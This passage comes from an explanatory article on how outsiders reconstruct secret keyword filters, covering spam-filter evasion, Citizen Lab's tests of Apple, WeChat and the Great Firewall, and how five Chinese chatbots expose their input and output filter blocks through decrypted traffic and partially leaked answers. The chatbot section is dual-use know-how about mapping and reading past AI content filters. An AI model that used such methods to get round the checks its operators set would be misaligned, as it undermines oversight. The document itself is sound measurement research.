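| 7 | 4,389 | 3 | 118 | 8 | 34.9 | 100% |
| 52 | 193,109 | 6 | 37,020 | 818 | 5.1 | 80.8% |
| 70 | 445,949 | 15 | 17,133 | 115 | 25.9 | 98.6% |
| 135 | 1,077,315 | 24 | 433,177 | 4,595 | 2.5 | 93.3% |
| 164 | 2,417,741 | 29 | 118,611 | 429 | 20.3 | 90.9% |
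| 179 | 770,237 | 14 | 80,283 | 1,408 | 9.4 | 8.9% |

The symbolic method used about 15 times fewer queries on average, but this is the mean of 15 ratios, and the small filters raise it. Over the whole set, membership queries fell from about 10.7 million to 1.2 million, a factor of nearly nine, while equivalence queries rose from 243 to 11,913.

The rise matters because no operator answers equivalence queries. Argyros and colleagues could answer them because they had the original filters to compare each model with. An outsider can instead check the model against random samples, as Angluin suggested. If the model and the filter agree on 299 random messages, the outsider can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of messages. But this check can miss rare rules. If a rule blocks one message in 100,000, a model that left it out would almost certainly pass, and would be wrong about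 exactly the messages the outsider cares about.

Argyros and colleagues also tested replacing each equivalence query with a single probe. The symbolic learner then recovered about 90% of the states on average, but the researchers had drawn the probe strings from the filter's own rule, which a real outsider wouldn't have. For the largest filter, the learner stopped after 428 membership queries with only 16 of the 179 states. The probes could reveal that a model let through something the filter blocks, but not that it blocked too much, which is presumably why such a crude copy passed. The share of states recovered also doesn't measure how many messages the copy would classify correctly.

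Larger alphabets make the classical approach impractical. In *The Learnability of Symbolic Automata*, Argyros and D'Antoni ran a later symbolic learner on 15 regular expressions with an alphabet of 65,536 characters, enough for most of the world's scripts. A leading successor to L* ran out of memory on every one. The failure was inherent in the approach, because any method that treats each character separately needs queries in proportion to the alphabet's size. For 128 states and this alphabet, the minimum is around 59 million.

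The symbolic learner finished all 15, but some took far more queries than others. A filter with 179 states took 66,477 membership queries, while one with 175 states took 3.2 million. Argyros and D'Antoni attribute the difference to large character classes, which are instructions that cover long, irregular sets of characters. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to copy.

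### Strings nobody can guess

Some rules take too many questions to learn by any method of this kind. Angluin considered a hidden set that contains a single string of *n* binary digits, which could be any of 2ⁿ strings. Suppose an opponent answers "no" to every membership query and doesn't choose the string in advance. Each answer rules out only the string that the learner just tried. In the worst case the learner therefore needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, however it chooses them.

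If a filter blocks only one particular message of 12 random letters, a tester has about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possible messages to search, and trying them all at one a second would take three billion years. If the filter instead blocks any message that contains the string, the tester can fit about a thousand candidates into a 1,024-character post, but the search would still take around three million years. Argyros and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit and cannot be relied on to find a "magic string" that puts a program into a hidden state.

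The theorem counts all possible strings, not just the plausible ones, and there are about 309 million strings of six letters. But listed words have meanings, so a tester can find a word like "casino" by trying the words in a dictionary.

An operator could deliberately block unguessable strings, but there would be little point, because nobody sends a random string by accident. If the string is, say, a scrambled web address from a spam campaign, researchers would never guess it, but the spammer the rule is meant to stop already has it.

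Long combinations come closest to being both useful and hard to guess. A dictionary of 50,000 words contains about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sets of four, which is more than the number of 12-letter strings and far too many to try one at a time. But the words in a combination usually belong to the same subject, and people writing about that subject will use them together. Once the filter has blocked one 1,024-character article containing all four, halving finds them in about 84 probes.

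### Evading without copying

A spammer who only wants to evade the filter doesn't need most of this. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) introduced the measure that Nelson and colleagues later used for how much a spammer has to alter a message. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, then looks for the smallest change to the message they would ideally send that gets it through.

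The problem is interesting because some passing messages serve the spammer better than others. If they were all equally good, the spammer could use the one given at the start and would need no probes. A plain blocklist is also easy, as the change from "casino" to "club" showed.

Lowd and Meek mainly studied linear classifiers, which many spam filters used. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message a weight, adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features can vary continuously, a spammer can estimate every weight closely with a polynomial number of probes. The spammer can then get a message past the filter with a change as close to the smallest possible as they like.

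Copying the filter becomes much harder when each word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the result is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. But they also proved that a spammer who counts every changed word equally can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again using a polynomial number of probes.

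The search starts with the passing message and makes it more like the ideal one. It drops a change, or replaces two changes with one, whenever the filter still passes the result. The final message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If another passing message had fewer than half as many, at least one of its changes would have to lower the spam score more than two of the current ones combined, and the search would have made that exchange. The spammer ends up with a good message but only a partial idea of the filter's weights.

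Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, of which the simulated spammer knew between 1,000 and 23,000 English words. Over half of the successful searches found a message that needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst found one that needed 50% more. The median number of probes ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other, the search failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the message never revealed a feature that mattered.

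Even the highest median was less than one probe per feature, so the searches took fewer probes than copying the filter would have. But 9,000 test emails is a lot of work for one advert. Lowd and Meek say that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyze and that knowledge of the subject could sharply reduce the number of probes. Their spammer also sought nearly the best possible wording, while a real one may accept any wording that sells.

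Nelson and colleagues' theorem extends this result from linear classifiers to convex sets. Convexity helps largely because it makes halving possible. If the set of passing texts is convex, the filter's answer changes only once along a straight line from a passing text to the blocked text that the spammer wants to send. Repeatedly halving the line therefore locates the boundary in that direction with a few probes. Nelson and colleagues use this method to search for a passing text close to the blocked one, without estimating the whole boundary.

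Evasion isn't always easier than copying, though. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that passes exactly two messages. The spammer knows one of them and would rather send the other, but can find it only by a lucky guess or an exponential search. The filter is an extreme version of the permission-based design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, which a forum can hardly use.

### Wrong answers, limits and bans

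Real filters don't always answer consistently, and one wrong answer sends an ordinary halving search into the wrong half, wasting every later probe. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 20-probe search gets all its answers right only 36% of the time. Sending each probe five times and taking the majority answer raises that to about 98%, but requires 100 probes instead of 20.

Random errors therefore multiply the number of probes without changing how it grows. Better methods than simple repetition exist. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) describes methods that, under some conditions, need close to the theoretical minimum number of tests even when answers are unreliable. An operator who introduced 5% errors on purpose would block one harmless message in 20, which seems like a lot of disruption just to make a tester send 80 more messages. For classifiers,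 Lowd and Meek left the effect of noise as an open question.

Repetition only helps if the errors are independent. Citizen Lab suspected that some platforms ran several servers with slightly different blocklists, so quick repeats might all reach the same server. After isolating each combination, its researchers retested it twice, waiting an hour before each retest. If the answers disagreed, they either started over from a shorter result or gave up on that text. The repeats started from the few words already isolated, so they added hours but few probes.

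Rate limits also leave the number of probes unchanged, but they spread the probes over more time. The effect depends on what the outsider wants. The table assumes a limit of 100 probes a day and leaves out equivalence queries.

| Task | Probes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating one word in a blocked 1,024-character post | 20 | Less than a day |
| Isolating a three-word combination in the same post | 63 | Less than a day |
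| Near-cheapest evasion of a spam filter, lowest median | 9,000 | 3 months |
| Finding 1,045 words among 505,902, in large groups | 11,850 | 4 months |
| Copying the 164-state web filter, symbolic method | 118,611 | 3 years |
| Near-cheapest evasion of a spam filter, highest median | 261,000 | 7 years |
| Copying the 164-state web filter, L* | 2,417,741 | 66 years |

Extra accounts shorten these times in proportion, so a rate limit is only as strong as the restrictions on opening accounts.

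A ban usually depends on how many messages the filter blocks rather than how many the tester sends. Suppose the forum closes an account after a fixed number of blocked messages, and a tester with one account wants to find where a word ends in a 1,024-character post. If the forum allows ten blocked messages, ten probes are enough. With three, the worst case is 19 probes, and with two it is 45. With one, the tester has to lengthen the text one character at a time and may need 1,023 probes.

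Bans also penalise efficient testing, because an operator who counts blocked messages will notice the efficient tester sooner. Testing 505,902 words one by one triggers exactly 1,045 blocks. Group testing needs far fewer messages because each one is about as likely to be blocked as not, but this means the filter blocks several thousand of them.

A penalty can also corrupt the answers. When Citizen Lab tested Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, repeated searching eventually produced empty results for every query, sensitive or not, so further searches couldn't show which terms were blocked. Solving the site's captchas, the puzzles meant to keep out automated software, didn't help, and the team stopped testing Douyin early.

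The proofs also assume that the rule stays the same during the search. A search that takes three years will produce a mixture of old and new rules if the operator updates the filter every month. Lowd and Meek asked whether what a spammer learns about a classifier today would still be useful after retraining, and left the question open. A spammer can check whether a lasting blocklist entry such as "casino" is still there by sending one message.

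## Probing keyword filters on networks, chat apps and shops

Researchers can check one suspected word by sending a single message. To recover the whole list, they have to decide which words to try and how to interpret the result when a word gets through, since a live filter may have missed it or the operator may have changed the list. Between 2007 and 2022, several teams rebuilt parts of real blocklists this way, mostly from filters that censor speech in China.

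### Choosing candidates by association

The Great Firewall, the Chinese government's system for filtering internet traffic, includes a filter that scans unencrypted web requests for keywords. When it finds one, it sends the computers at both ends a reset, a signal that ends the connection. A researcher abroad can therefore test a word without opening an account, by putting it in a request to a Chinese website and watching for a reset.

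The tests are slow, though. In 2007, the two computers could not communicate for 90 seconds after a reset. For *ConceptDoppler*, Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007) waited 100 seconds after each reset and five seconds after each word that passed. They took 942,033 terms from the text of links in Chinese Wikipedia. At five seconds each, testing every term once on a single route would take about 55 days. The team wanted regular readings from many places, so it needed a much shorter list.

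To get one, the researchers used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that infers which terms are related from the documents they appear in. They began with a table that had a row for each term and a column for each of 94,863 articles. Each cell recorded how prominent the term was in that article, with less weight for terms that turn up everywhere. They then compressed the table to 600 dimensions, which keeps the strongest patterns and discards much of the accident in how individual writers choose words. Each term became a vector, a list of 600 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measured how related the terms were:

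similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Two terms can score close to 1 without ever appearing in the same article, as long as they keep similar company.

The researchers chose twelve starting concepts. Some were plainly sensitive, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, while others, such as "tsunami" and "Germany", were more speculative. They tested the 2,500 terms closest to each concept and found 122 blocked terms. The list for Zhao Ziyang, the Communist Party leader who lost power in 1989, contained 16 of them, and the "tsunami" list contained three. A control list of 2,500 random terms contained four.

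Searching by association made the work practical, but the control list suggests that it missed most of the blocked terms. If four in 2,500 is typical, the full vocabulary contained about 1,500 blocked terms. Because this estimate rests on only four terms, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 400 to 3,900, but even 400 is more than three times what the researchers found.

There were probably fewer rules than blocked terms. "Disguised reform-through-labour" seems to have triggered the filter only because it contains "reform-through-labour", which the researchers also found blocked. The filter also blocked the name of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the phrase "conversion rate", and the reasons for these odder entries can't be determined from a list of blocked phrases alone.

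Nearly a third of the terms that first appeared to be blocked were false positives, which the team removed by hand. The filter also missed requests it should have blocked. When the team sent "FALUN", a word known to be on the list, to one Chinese website over 72 hours, the filter at times let through more than a quarter of the requests, possibly because the network was busy. On the routes to 84 of 296 Chinese hosts, it never reacted to the word. An outsider therefore can't treat one unblocked request as proof that a word is allowed. Crandall and colleagues compared the system to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because a guard might be watching. Such a filter can discourage people even if it misses a lot.

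### Apple's engraving service

Apple engraves short messages on some of its products, and its filter was much easier to probe. As the customer types, the shop's web page sends the text to an Apple server, which replies with an error or an approval. Citizen Lab sent text directly to the server, which had a separate address for each region, and tested the filters for the United States, Canada, Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China.

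The researchers pooled 505,902 candidate keywords from blocklists that earlier research had found in Chinese chat apps, live-streaming services, mobile games and public code repositories. In May and June 2021 they submitted every keyword in every region, making just over three million checks before any follow-up. They tested the keywords as iPad engravings because an AirTag, Apple's small tracking device, has room for only four characters. They found 1,105 rules, of which 1,045 applied in mainland China.

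#### Which check gave the answer

A rejection was useful only if the researchers knew what had caused it. Apple's server ran several checks with different error messages, so they wrote engravings that broke two rules at once and noted which error came back. For AirTags, the order was:

1. a security check for text that resembles computer code
2. a check for lower-case letters
3. a limit of four characters
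4. the keyword rules
5. a check for scripts that the region does not support
6. a check that the text physically fits.

For iPads, the second and third checks did not apply.

The keyword filter's error text was a request to resubmit the message, with initials, lucky numbers and emoji as suggestions. It didn't mention a banned word, but no other check produced that text, so it was a certain sign that the keyword filter had rejected the message.

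Apple checked engravings for banned keywords before checking whether it supported the script. It does not engrave Korean characters in mainland China, yet the Korean word for pornography produced the keyword error there, while any of its characters alone produced the script error. The word was therefore on the list even though no customer in that region could have had it engraved. If Apple had checked the script first, outside testers could not have detected entries like this.

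#### From a blocked text to a rule

When the filter blocked a candidate, the researchers trimmed it one character at a time, first from the end and then from the beginning. Halving would have saved little on texts this short. But simple deletion can mislead. If the list contains both "CONDOM" and "CONDOMS", deleting the "S" from "CONDOMS" leaves a text that the filter still blocks, but under a different rule. So at each step the researchers also tried the text with a double quotation mark before the last letter. `CONDOM"S` passed, so they knew that the "S" belonged to the rule they were isolating.

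They then added "~Q" after the keyword to test whether the rule still applied when other letters followed it, and "Q~" before the keyword to test the same for letters in front. They chose "Q" because it is rare in English, and the tilde made the extra letter less likely to form another listed word by accident. Each rule had one of four forms. Here is how each form would treat four engravings if the keyword were "POO", one of the words that Apple blocked in all six regions.

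| Form of the rule | SHAMPOO | POOL | SPOON | S.POO N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate word only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Any text before it | Blocked | Passes | Passes | Blocked |
| Any text after it | Passes | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| Any text on both sides | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The stricter forms may be meant to avoid the Scunthorpe problem, named after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. The last column shows that the filter also counts a full stop or a space as a boundary, so it treats "POO" in "S.POO N" as a separate word.

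The filter also ignored spaces, full stops, hyphens, underscores, asterisks and stars inside a keyword, so it blocked "P.O O". It allowed "PXOO" and versions with a comma or semicolon in the middle.

Apple's filter also caught disguised spellings. In English words, it treated a zero as an "O" and a "K" as a "C", and it ignored extra copies of "N" and "L". It still matched a word if any "E" was left out or repeated. Citizen Lab found these substitutions by looking for patterns in the blocked candidates, and it lists the evident ones without claiming the list is complete.

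These rules explain why Apple refused to engrave the word "banner", which a customer had complained about on Twitter. Apple's list contains "BEANER", an ethnic slur. Dropping the first "E" gives "BANER", and doubling the "N" gives "BANNER". The customer could not have worked this out from the error message. Publishing the blocklist without the matching rules would not have helped much either, because "banner" isn't on it.

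The substitutions differed between languages, so they also helped to trace where entries came from. In French words, a "4" could stand for an "A" and an exclamation mark for an "I". Apple blocked "NAZI" in Canada but not in the United States, and since the Canadian filter also caught "N4S!", the entry probably came from a French list. Canada used three lists (American English, British English and French), while the United States used only the American English one. This explains why the two countries differed, but not why only the French list had the word.

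#### Where the list came from

Political terms made up 458 of the mainland entries. Apple applied 174 of these in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan, where Citizen Lab knew of no law that would justify them. Every Taiwanese rule also appeared on the Hong Kong list, and every Hong Kong rule on the mainland one. Apple probably cut the lists down from the largest rather than building them up from the smallest, because the Hong Kong and Taiwan lists contained simplified characters that Apple would not engrave in those places anyway. Apple had little reason to add such entries, but could easily have overlooked them when shortening a longer list.

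Apple seems to have taken its mainland list from other sources too. The list included the address of a pop singer's fan forum that had been offline since 2005, abuse aimed at the customer service staff of an online game, and the names of ten people called Zhang, most of them of no obvious political interest. Citizen Lab found the forum and the customer service insults in a long run of entries on a NetEase mobile game's list, and Apple blocked nearly all the entries in that run. The ten names were in a similar run on the list from the streaming program Sina Show.

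The researchers compared the chance of this being a coincidence to that of throwing 50 dice and getting at least 47 sixes, about 3 × 10⁻³³. That number can't be taken literally, because dice are independent, while neighbouring entries on a blocklist tend to cover the same subject, so two separate censors might well pick several of them. The customer service insults are better evidence, since it is hard to think of a reason for Apple to ban them on an iPad. Apple replied that it curated its rules largely by hand and that no third party or government agency took part.

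#### The retest

The researchers repeated the test in the last full week of February 2022. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Condition* reports that Apple had dropped its Chinese political rules in Taiwan but kept them in Hong Kong. Apple had also added a rule against "PORN" in all six regions. The researchers could be sure this rule was new because their 2021 tests would have detected it.

They were less sure whether other rules were new. This time they had also tested profanities extracted from the iPhone's software, which uses them to filter captions for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. With these words they found further rules, including one against "GOBSHITE" in every region. Apple may have added these rules since the first study, or the first study may have missed them because it tested no words that would trigger them.

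A third group of rules became detectable only after Apple removed a broader rule. In 2021 the Taiwan and Hong Kong filters blocked any text containing the Chinese character for "feces", so no probe could have revealed any narrower rule against a longer phrase containing it. By 2022 the broad rule was gone, and probes found narrower rules against two such phrases. In mainland China, by contrast, a new rule against the character for "love" hid three older rules about sex and romance.

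One of the phrases that surfaced in mainland China, about the decline of a television gala, appears to come from a 2003 news article, so Citizen Lab thinks it was probably on the list from the start. Hidden entries like this make no difference to customers, because the filter rejects their text either way, but they matter to anyone who wants to know when a company decided to ban something.

### Keyword combinations on WeChat

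Testing a dictionary one word at a time works poorly on WeChat, because many of its rules are keyword combinations. One rule required both "Xi Jinping" and a phrase meaning "three consecutive terms", so a message with only the name would not trigger it.

Researchers use whole news articles as test messages. For Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020), on censorship during the coronavirus pandemic, a program collected articles from the front pages of news sites and sent each one to a group chat from an account with a Canadian phone number. The chat's other two members were an account with a mainland Chinese number and a second Canadian account, which did nothing.

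This arrangement follows from how WeChat applies its rules. In 2016, Citizen Lab found that WeChat filtered keywords only for accounts registered to mainland phone numbers, and continued to do so if the user later switched to a foreign number. It also blocked more keywords in group chats than in one-to-one conversations. WeChat gives no notice when it blocks a message, so researchers check whether the article reaches the mainland account.

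When an article fails to arrive, researchers know only that something in its several hundred words triggered the filter. Xiong and Knockel studied the program that earlier projects had used to identify the words responsible, and found it slow and subtly flawed. According to Lantern's summary of their work, that program needed an average of 342.72 messages per article and gave a wrong result in 44% of test cases. Their new program needed an average of 35.47 messages.

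Repeated words were the main cause of the errors. If an article mentions a listed word twice, deleting either mention leaves the other in place, and the filter still blocks the message. A program that then treats the word as irrelevant will leave it out of the combination. News articles often repeat their key terms, so the flaw affected the words the researchers were looking for. Overlapping words also caused errors, because WeChat counted two listed words as present even when the last character of one was also the first character of the next. None of the earlier published methods handled this correctly.

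An error rate of 44% also casts some doubt on the keyword combinations that earlier studies isolated with the older program. The articles really were blocked, so conclusions about which subjects WeChat censors should still be reasonably reliable, but the exact wording of the rules is less certain.

#### Accounts became the limit

Chinese platforms had begun to require phone numbers from real mobile contracts instead of cheap virtual numbers, and they banned test accounts that sent too much sensitive content. Between September 2017 and October 2018, the project collected 5,521 articles and confirmed 1,956 combinations. According to Lantern's summary, the cost of registration was the main limit on the project's size.

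At the average rates, working through 5,521 articles would take about 196,000 messages with the new program and 1.9 million with the old one. Both totals are below the three million checks that Citizen Lab ran against Apple in two months. But every WeChat message had to come from an account that the company could close, whereas Apple's server accepted checks from anyone.

This is probably the most useful comparison in the field studies for an operator deciding how to protect a list. Both companies kept their rules secret on their own servers. WeChat's rules were hard to collect because each probe was linked to a phone number. That link also burdens ordinary users, who have to provide a phone number to send a message.

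### The Great Firewall again, with "search"

*Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?* (Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues, 2021) examined the network filter more than a decade after ConceptDoppler. The team rented computers in mainland China, Hong Kong and several other countries and sent web requests between them. Running their own servers let them control exactly where a keyword appeared and avoid any special treatment the filter might give well-known websites.

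The team tested three sets of candidates. The first was a list that the researcher Xia Chu published in 2014 after probing 50 million Wikipedia addresses. The second came from the titles of popular Wikipedia articles in 2020. The third and largest contained 16,475 terms that the team selected, with help from native speakers, from about 63,200 keywords in Citizen Lab's collection of chat app blocklists.

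More than 85% of the 2014 list no longer triggered the filter. Of the 451 entries in simplified Chinese or Latin script, 78 still did, as did about eight of the 218 in traditional characters. The entries still blocked concerned subjects that have been sensitive for decades, such as the Tiananmen protests, foreign news services and software for getting around censorship. Newly blocked terms included some about Covid-19.

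The turnover may be a little lower than it looks. Chu probed with Wikipedia addresses, and some of the rules Chu found included the name of a website. Probes to the newer team's own servers would not have triggered a rule that applied only to Wikipedia, so that rule would count as gone even if it was still on the list.

The researchers noticed by accident that the filter blocked the Chinese word "falun" in an address that contained the English word "search", but not in one that contained "update". Further tests showed that the filter used two lists. On typical routes, 15 of the surviving 78 entries triggered the filter in any request, and the other 63 did so only when "search" was also present. The team tried the 10,000 most common other English words and three Chinese words related to searching, and none had the same effect.

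Testing the same candidates without "search" in the request would have found 15 blocked terms and missed four-fifths of the total, with no sign in the results that any were missing. This is a kind of keyword combination, but one half of it is in a part of the request that a tester would normally treat as incidental.

#### Blocked phrases and the rules behind them

The candidates from chat apps produced far more blocks, with 1,221 of them triggering the filter from one computer in Beijing. Many shared text, so the team used Xiong and Knockel's method to find the shortest strings responsible. They found that 68 strings accounted for all 1,221 phrases, and "June Fourth", the date of the Tiananmen massacre, accounted for more than half.

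An outsider who knew those 68 strings could predict all 1,221 results. The number of blocked samples is therefore a poor measure of how much secret information a list contains, because it depends heavily on how many variations of the same phrase the tester tried.

The filter also matched site names crudely, blocking requests to any site whose name contained "falundafa.org", the address of a Falun Gong website. This included the nonexistent "enfalundafa.org" and even names with extra letters after "org", which could not exist. The researchers established this with only a dozen real or made-up names, much as Citizen Lab had used a tilde and a "Q".

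#### Different answers in different places

On average, the filter missed about a quarter of the requests it should have blocked. It also disrupted 1–3% of requests that should have passed, and for 90 seconds after a real block it interfered with most further requests to the same server. The team therefore repeated each test until it got the same answer ten times in a row. If misses occurred independently a quarter of the time, ten in a row would happen about once in a million attempts.

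Repeating a test does not help if the filter is off along the whole route. The team's computer in Pittsburgh could send any keyword to its server in Shanghai without being blocked, but the filter regularly blocked its requests to Beijing. Tests from the four computers in mainland China found the same set of blocked words, although some of these computers encountered blocks on only some routes. Tests from computers outside mainland China found somewhat larger sets, which differed from one computer to another. Some pandemic terms, including "coronavirus" and "remdesivir", triggered the filter only in requests from abroad.

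Rambert and colleagues therefore question whether tests from outside China reflect what people inside it experience. ConceptDoppler sent all its probes from outside. Its 122 terms are still evidence of how the filter treated incoming traffic in 2007, but a user in Beijing may have found different terms blocked.

### What sample testing cannot find

Every list in these studies may be incomplete, because the filter may also block words that nobody tested. A random control group, like the one in ConceptDoppler, allows a rough estimate of how many blocked words were missed. The Apple study took all of its candidates from existing blocklists, so its results can't be used to make this estimate.

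Those candidates suited Apple well because it appears to have copied parts of its list from the same family of lists that Citizen Lab was testing with. This may not apply elsewhere. Chinese companies usually write their own lists, because the authorities hold each company responsible for what appears on its platform. Citizen Lab notes that companies with inadequate controls can face fines or lose their licences. The overlap between lists is therefore often small. Only 8% of the chat app keywords that Rambert and colleagues tried had any effect on the Great Firewall, even after the team had picked out the most likely ones. A company that wrote an unusual list from scratch could keep much more of it hidden from this kind of test than Apple did.

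Researchers who study blocked websites have the same problem and have tried to automate the choice of candidates. *Automatically Generating a Large, Culture-Specific Blocklist for China* (Hounsel, Mittal and Feamster, 2018) describes an earlier system, FilteredWeb, which extracts distinctive words from pages known to be blocked, enters them into a search engine and tests the pages that come back. Tang, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach in *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* to produce 119,255 new web addresses on 35,147 domains, which they tested from eleven locations over four months.

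This is close to ConceptDoppler's idea, with a search engine in place of the statistics. It reduces the manual work and helps a list of candidates keep up with the news. But it still starts from subjects that somebody has already identified, so it is likely to miss a banned subject unconnected to any of them.

Probing an automatic filter also does not show what human reviewers would reject. In 2020 a customer in Hong Kong asked Apple to engrave "liberate HKERS" on a product, and the keyword filter accepted the phrase. An Apple employee later phoned to say that "higher-ups" had not approved it and, according to the customer, would not put the reason in writing. Citizen Lab's tests would have recorded the phrase as allowed. The episode suggests that human review protected Apple's policy better than the secrecy of the list did, since customers can try different wordings on the web page until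 one passes.

A reconstructed list may not stay accurate for long. Citizen Lab published its Taiwan findings in August 2021, and six months later the political part was out of date, possibly because of the publication itself. Rambert and colleagues repeated their measurements of the Great Firewall every week for a month and found that a median of 440 keywords were added and 680 removed per week, on a list that seemed to have only about 1,200 entries at a time.

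Much of the apparent turnover probably came from requests taking different routes and from the filter missing keywords that were still on the list. The computer in Guangzhou detected only one or two changes in the whole month, while the one in Pittsburgh detected almost 1,000 in some weeks. A government rewriting its list fast enough to make any copy useless within a fortnight should have produced changes everywhere. To tell a real deletion from a missed block, researchers have to test from several places at once for months, which Rambert and colleagues said they intended to do.

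## What AI services reveal when they block a request

Chatbots are in one way easier to measure than the Great Firewall, because their operators check messages on their own servers, so the route a request takes across the internet matters much less. The difficulty is telling apart refusals that look alike on screen. In a study presented at a network security conference in February 2026, Ablove and colleagues distinguished them by reading the traffic of five Chinese services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen.

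The researchers and three experts on Chinese censorship wrote 80 questions on sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 a program typed the questions into each service's web page, pausing between keystrokes as a person would. It opened a new chat for each question so that earlier ones couldn't affect the result. Meanwhile the researchers recorded and decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the service.

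### Reading the traffic

A chatbot's answer normally reaches the browser in small pieces, over a connection that stays open until the model finishes. Along with the text, the service sends labels the user never sees, for example to mark the start of a web search or the end of the answer. The researchers worked out the usual order of events for each service and looked for chats that did not follow it.

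How much of the response had arrived showed at which stage the service blocked the request. If neither a search nor an answer had started, the service had blocked the question. If search results had arrived but no answer text, it had blocked the request after the search. If part of an answer had arrived, it had blocked the answer.

Three services made this easy by sending explicit codes. DeepSeek normally ended an answer with a code meaning "stop", but ended blocked ones with a code meaning "content filter". Qwen's error included a field that gave the stage as "input" or "output". Doubao took more work because it sent its pop-up notices over a separate connection, so the researchers had to match each notice to a question. They also looked at how the text arrived. If a stock apology came in one piece with nothing before it, Doubao had blocked the question, but if the apology came after most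 of an answer, it had blocked the answer.

The last column of the table counts the queries, out of 240, that each service blocked in at least one of five runs.

| Service | Sign of a blocked question | Sign of a blocked answer | Queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Pop-up suggesting a new subject, with no search or answer | No error, but the page shows only part of the answer | 186 |
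| Kimi | Content-filter code | The same code, partway through the answer | 117 |
| DeepSeek | Content-filter code | The same code, partway through the answer | 88 |
| Qwen | Rejected request, marked "input" | Error marked "output" | 62 |
| Doubao | Pop-up and a stock apology | Pop-up, with the apology cutting the answer short | 14 |

Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao, although the same regulator oversees both. As with the chat apps, each company seems to have decided for itself what to block. A low count doesn't prove that a service is more open, because the table leaves out refusals that result from a model's training.

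### Answers that arrived and then disappeared

When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, their browser received an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. Qwen and DeepSeek usually cut off blocked answers so late that the text sent was nearly as long as a normal answer. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer and hid most of it on the page, sometimes leaving only a word or two visible.

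Partial answers leak because services show text while the model is still generating it. A service could withhold the answer until its filter had checked all of it, but users would wait longer. Avoiding that delay doesn't justify Baidu-Chat's leak, because the service kept sending text that it wasn't going to display.

Search results leaked too. Kimi found an average of 27 links per query, and if it blocked the chat after the search, the links had already reached the user's device. Of the 33 sites that appeared most often across the five services, seven are inaccessible in mainland China, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

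Some services also sent labels that look like internal notes. Doubao attached a risk number from 0 to 13 to its messages, and every block had a 1, 5, 6 or 13. Ablove and colleagues don't explain what the numbers mean, but an outsider could use them to sort blocks into groups. Qwen sent subject tags such as "Politics" and "Core Socialist Values" for questions it had answered. Those tags may only organise chats, so they are weaker evidence about the filter.

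The partial answers are probably the most useful leak for reconstruction. An outsider who triggers an output filter normally never sees the text that set it off, but here they see most of it. The cut-off point only roughly indicates the offending words, because the service may have sent more text before the filter acted. Ablove and colleagues warn in their conference slides that these leaks may not last, and the services were already changing during the research.

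### Which blocks repeat

Four services blocked the same questions on every run: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Baidu-Chat blocked only one question on arrival, because it nearly always started preparing a search first. The team did not test from mainland China, but in February 2025 it had also tried the services from public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where the four blocked questions just as consistently.

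Of the 349 queries with an answer blocked in at least one run, only 29 (8%) had answers blocked in all five. There were only 240 queries, so the 349 must include a query once for each service that blocked its answer. The paper's breakdown of the 29 by service adds up to 32, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

The same blocklist could produce both patterns because the model writes a new answer each time, so these results don't show that the output filters behave randomly. The most consistent output blocks fit this explanation, because they came from questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive term, such as "Xi Jinping" when the question is who leads China.

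Differences between languages are a better clue that a filter is a blocklist than consistent blocking is, because a learned classifier also normally gives the same text the same score. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed territory in English, yet usually answered both in Chinese. Separate blocklists for each language could easily produce these differences, which shouldn't occur if the filter classified questions accurately by meaning.

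An outsider can therefore map the question filters with one probe per text, and the halving method should work on them much as it does on WeChat. A single probe provides little information about the answer filters. If a service blocks the answer to a question one time in five, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five runs will show no block, so the true number of queries subject to output blocking is probably higher than 349. Measuring a block rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 runs. The team limited itself to one run per service per day to avoid burdening the servers, so a single set of measurements would take more than three months.

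Web searches made the results even harder to interpret. DeepSeek completed a search in only about 15% of chats, excluding those where it blocked the question on arrival. It answered 22% of the time after searching and 88% when it skipped the search. Searching may have brought in sensitive material, or DeepSeek may have searched more often for questions that were already sensitive.

Refusals that come from a model's training also varied. Queries that led to such a refusal did so in three of five runs on average. Training can also change an answer without causing a refusal. Qwen was asked five times in simplified Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang lost his post. One answer described a normal rotation of officials, and the other four reported that he had been dismissed. No error code marks an answer like the first, so someone who asked only once could get it and have no sign that anything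 was wrong.

This variation makes an output filter harder to copy but not necessarily better at blocking, since a user of these chatbots may get an answer by asking the same question again.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

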